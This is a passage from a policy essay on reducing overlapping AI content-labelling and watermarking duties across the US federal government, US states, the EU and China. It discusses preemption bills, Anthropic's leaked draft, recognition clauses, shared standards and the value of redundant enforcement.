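Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A week later, the White House and Congress were discussing a different bargain, in which states would lose some power over AI in return for federal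 legislation on children's online safety (Tech Times, *Federal AI Preemption Talks*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). None of these proposals has become law, and bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 lapse. Democrats won control of Congress in November and will then decide what to revive.

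Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would displace state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting but spare those on child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said the company wants common standards for disclosing safety testing. Without a limit to safety testing, "public disclosure" could also cover a mark that tells the public a film is synthetic. If a court read the term that way, the bill would displace California's marking duty. Its federal rules would hardly replace that duty, because they concern disasters such as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

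In a statement included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino argues that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He says Anthropic's draft bill resolves ambiguity in the states' favour. Mowshowitz replies that the draft is not a very strong standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that passing a weak law now could forestall a stronger one later. Anthropic has conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and will rewrite it.

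Cimino's principle is a sensible test for labels too. A federal law should override California's marking requirements only if it requires marks that are at least as good.

### Simplification in the EU

The EU has already passed one law to simplify its AI rules, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also aims to simplify rules on data and cybersecurity. The regulation postponed the marking deadline for older generators by four months and gave the Commission more of the supervision, but it did not abolish any disclosure duty. The delay left viewers with unmarked output for longer and did not benefit providers that had their marks ready in August.

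The regulation shows how the EU can remove an overlap. According to the law firm Cobalt, AI in machinery now largely falls outside the AI Act, and the Commission will set safety requirements for it separately. The Commission may also reduce the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices and toys where the laws specific to those products protect people equally well.

Exempting broadcasters from the labelling rule in Article 50 of the AI Act would not work today, because the Audiovisual Media Services Directive contains no AI notice to replace it. If a revised directive included one, lawmakers could grant the exemption, and broadcasters would have a single rulebook for their notices. But a directive works through national laws, so a rule that is now uniform would exist in 27 versions.

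*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, found that each law is well targeted on its own, but that applying them all to the same companies often produces duplicate or unclear requirements. The burden may be heavier for small European companies than for multinationals, which can absorb it more easily.

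On AI content, they add that when different companies run the very large platform and the generator, those companies must cooperate technically to keep the marks available and consistent.

Graux and colleagues sort their remedies by how much law would have to change:

- **No new legislation.** Authorities could harmonise marking schemes under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and issue joint guidance so that companies can document compliance with several laws in one template.
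- **Small amendments.** The EU could borrow the "block exemption" from competition law, which frees companies from some obligations if they take a standard set of precautions. An advertiser that kept the official icon on screen throughout a film might, for example, no longer have to assess how each part of the audience would understand it.
- **A new structure.** Guidance agreed at EU level could automatically replace contrary national guidance. Eventually, common rules for all digital products could make a separate AI Act unnecessary.

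The study calls the final version of this structure naive in the short or even medium term. It also warns against acting on any of its suggestions immediately, because it was written before most of the AI Act applied and without definitive evidence of the Act's effects. It did not cover the audiovisual directive, so it offers little help to broadcasters.

The first group of remedies is the most useful for labels, and the Commission has partly adopted it by letting deployers use a very large platform's own labelling tool. Progress on the rest has been slow. The Commission planned to publish its general guidelines on how the AI Act interacts with platform, data protection and copyright law only after the legal deadline, according to MLex's *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*. Larger amendments are politically risky because reopening a law to remove duplicate duties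 also lets opponents attack the other duties. In 2025 the digital rights network EDRi urged the Commission to defend the AI Act against pressure to simplify it.

### Accepting compliance with another law

A recognition clause treats compliance with one law as compliance with another. Cobalt explains that, under such a clause in EU cybersecurity law, a high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. That declaration is the manufacturer's signed statement that the product meets the law.

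The AI Act also has a softer way to limit duplication. According to Graux and colleagues, its recitals let authorities presume that a very large platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act covers the AI Act's duties for the models it embeds, unless significant new risks emerge.

A clause on marks could treat a file as marked in California if its marks comply with Article 50(2) of the AI Act and include the details California requires, such as the system's version and the file's identifying number. The maker of the video generator would then have to prove the strength of its watermark only once. If California also stopped requiring those details, the maker would save slightly more, but a journalist could no longer learn which version of the system made a video.

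The clause could not be fully reciprocal. If the EU accepted Californian compliance for everything, it would give up text marking, which California does not require.

Recognition could also encourage regulatory arbitrage. China accepts an unsigned line of metadata as a mark. If the EU accepted Chinese marks, a generator's maker anywhere could choose that line as the cheapest way to comply, and the European watermark would soon become rare. Legislators can reduce this risk by recognising only specific requirements and reserving the right to withdraw recognition, but withdrawal is disruptive. In 2015 and again in 2020, the Court of Justice struck down the EU's acceptance of certain American privacy arrangements as adequate protection for Europeans' data, and thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

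None of the main disclosure laws in the EU, California, New York and China seems to accept compliance with another jurisdiction's law. California comes closest, since it lets a provider send users to another company's tool for checking marks. New York could easily accept California's notice about synthetic performers, but this would remove little duplication because one sentence in the film can already satisfy both states.

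### Common standards and icons

Legislators can keep their laws separate but refer to the same technical standard, so that one mark satisfies all of them. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's AI Transparency Act, says Californian lawmakers worked closely with the EU so that both laws could take effect together and help establish a common international framework. EU representatives were due to join him at a press conference in Sacramento, so the two sides probably were in contact.

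The EU adopted Article 50 in June 2024, before California's Act became law, and California later moved its start date to match, so Becker's claim that his bill created a global standard goes too far. PYMNTS's *EU, California Converge on AI Transparency Rules, Shifting Focus to Enterprise Governance* describes the two laws as independently developed, which is compatible with later coordination. If companies converge on one marking system, as Duane Morris predicted, complying with two marking laws will cost a large company much less than twice as much as complying with one.

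Companies that can afford to send engineers to committees tend to write the standards, so the standards may suit them better than a student using an open model. To sign a C2PA record, for instance, the student would have to obtain a recognised certificate. A law that named one technique would also be hard to update when a better one appeared. California avoids this by referring to widely recognised standards in general. China's fixed metadata format remains the main obstacle to a worldwide standard, although one file can hold both the Chinese format and the standard one.

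A benchmark for watermark robustness would be the most valuable thing to share. It could supply the missing threshold, so providers would know when they had done enough and authorities could compare watermarks. Companies would then have an incentive to build watermarks that survive the edits in the benchmark and neglect other edits, so the benchmark would need regular updates.

Icons are harder to share across jurisdictions than marks. The clearest designs include a word, which ties them to a language, and China, New York and California each require viewers to be told something different. A common symbol could still replace the various AI icons that platforms use, with local text beside it where the law requires more.

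### Fewer items that need a label

Legislators could also require labels on less content, as European broadcasters propose for deepfakes and the Reason Foundation for California's notice about synthetic performers.

The drawback of a narrow labelling rule is that viewers seem to trust unlabelled content slightly more. Such a rule is also harder to apply, because two companies may judge the same film differently.

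A reasonable compromise would require visible labels on less content but keep the marks on everything, so that anyone could still check an unlabelled film. California has moved in this direction by dropping the visible-label option for generators. The compromise depends on platforms preserving and reading the marks. It would be premature in Europe, where platforms have no firm duty to do either and still miss many marked files.

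### Reasons to keep several layers

Duplicate duties can protect people when one authority fails. Suppose that each of two authorities has a 30% chance of catching an unlabelled advertisement. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

If two overlapping duties rely on the same mark and a platform has stripped it, both fail, and the second authority adds almost nothing. A second duty is most useful when it depends on different evidence, such as an uploader's declaration alongside a mark, or when someone else can enforce it, such as a consumer organisation where the state has appointed no supervisor.

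Recent American cases show why states want to keep their own powers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, alleging that it had broken their deceptive trade practices laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). A month later, California sued the company, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). None of these suits is about AI labels, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. But if a federal law left enforcement to a single agency, the public would depend on that agency's willingness to act. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, for example, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model.

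Congress could set a federal floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules. A floor would give every American the benefit of basic marks on AI-generated content and still let California require platforms to display provenance data. It would save companies little, however, because they would keep designing their products for the strictest state. Only a ceiling would give them a single rule, but it would also prevent states from improving on that rule.

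Variation also lets legislators learn from one another's mistakes. Colorado repealed its rules on algorithmic discrimination on its own, before the federal campaign against them produced any result. Researchers could also compare California, which has dropped the optional visible label, with Washington, whose law copied that option, to find out whether it affects what people see.

That comparison would be difficult because a provider may offer the option nationwide once a single state requires it. Until someone collects the data, legislators will learn little from the differences between state laws that companies are paying to comply with.
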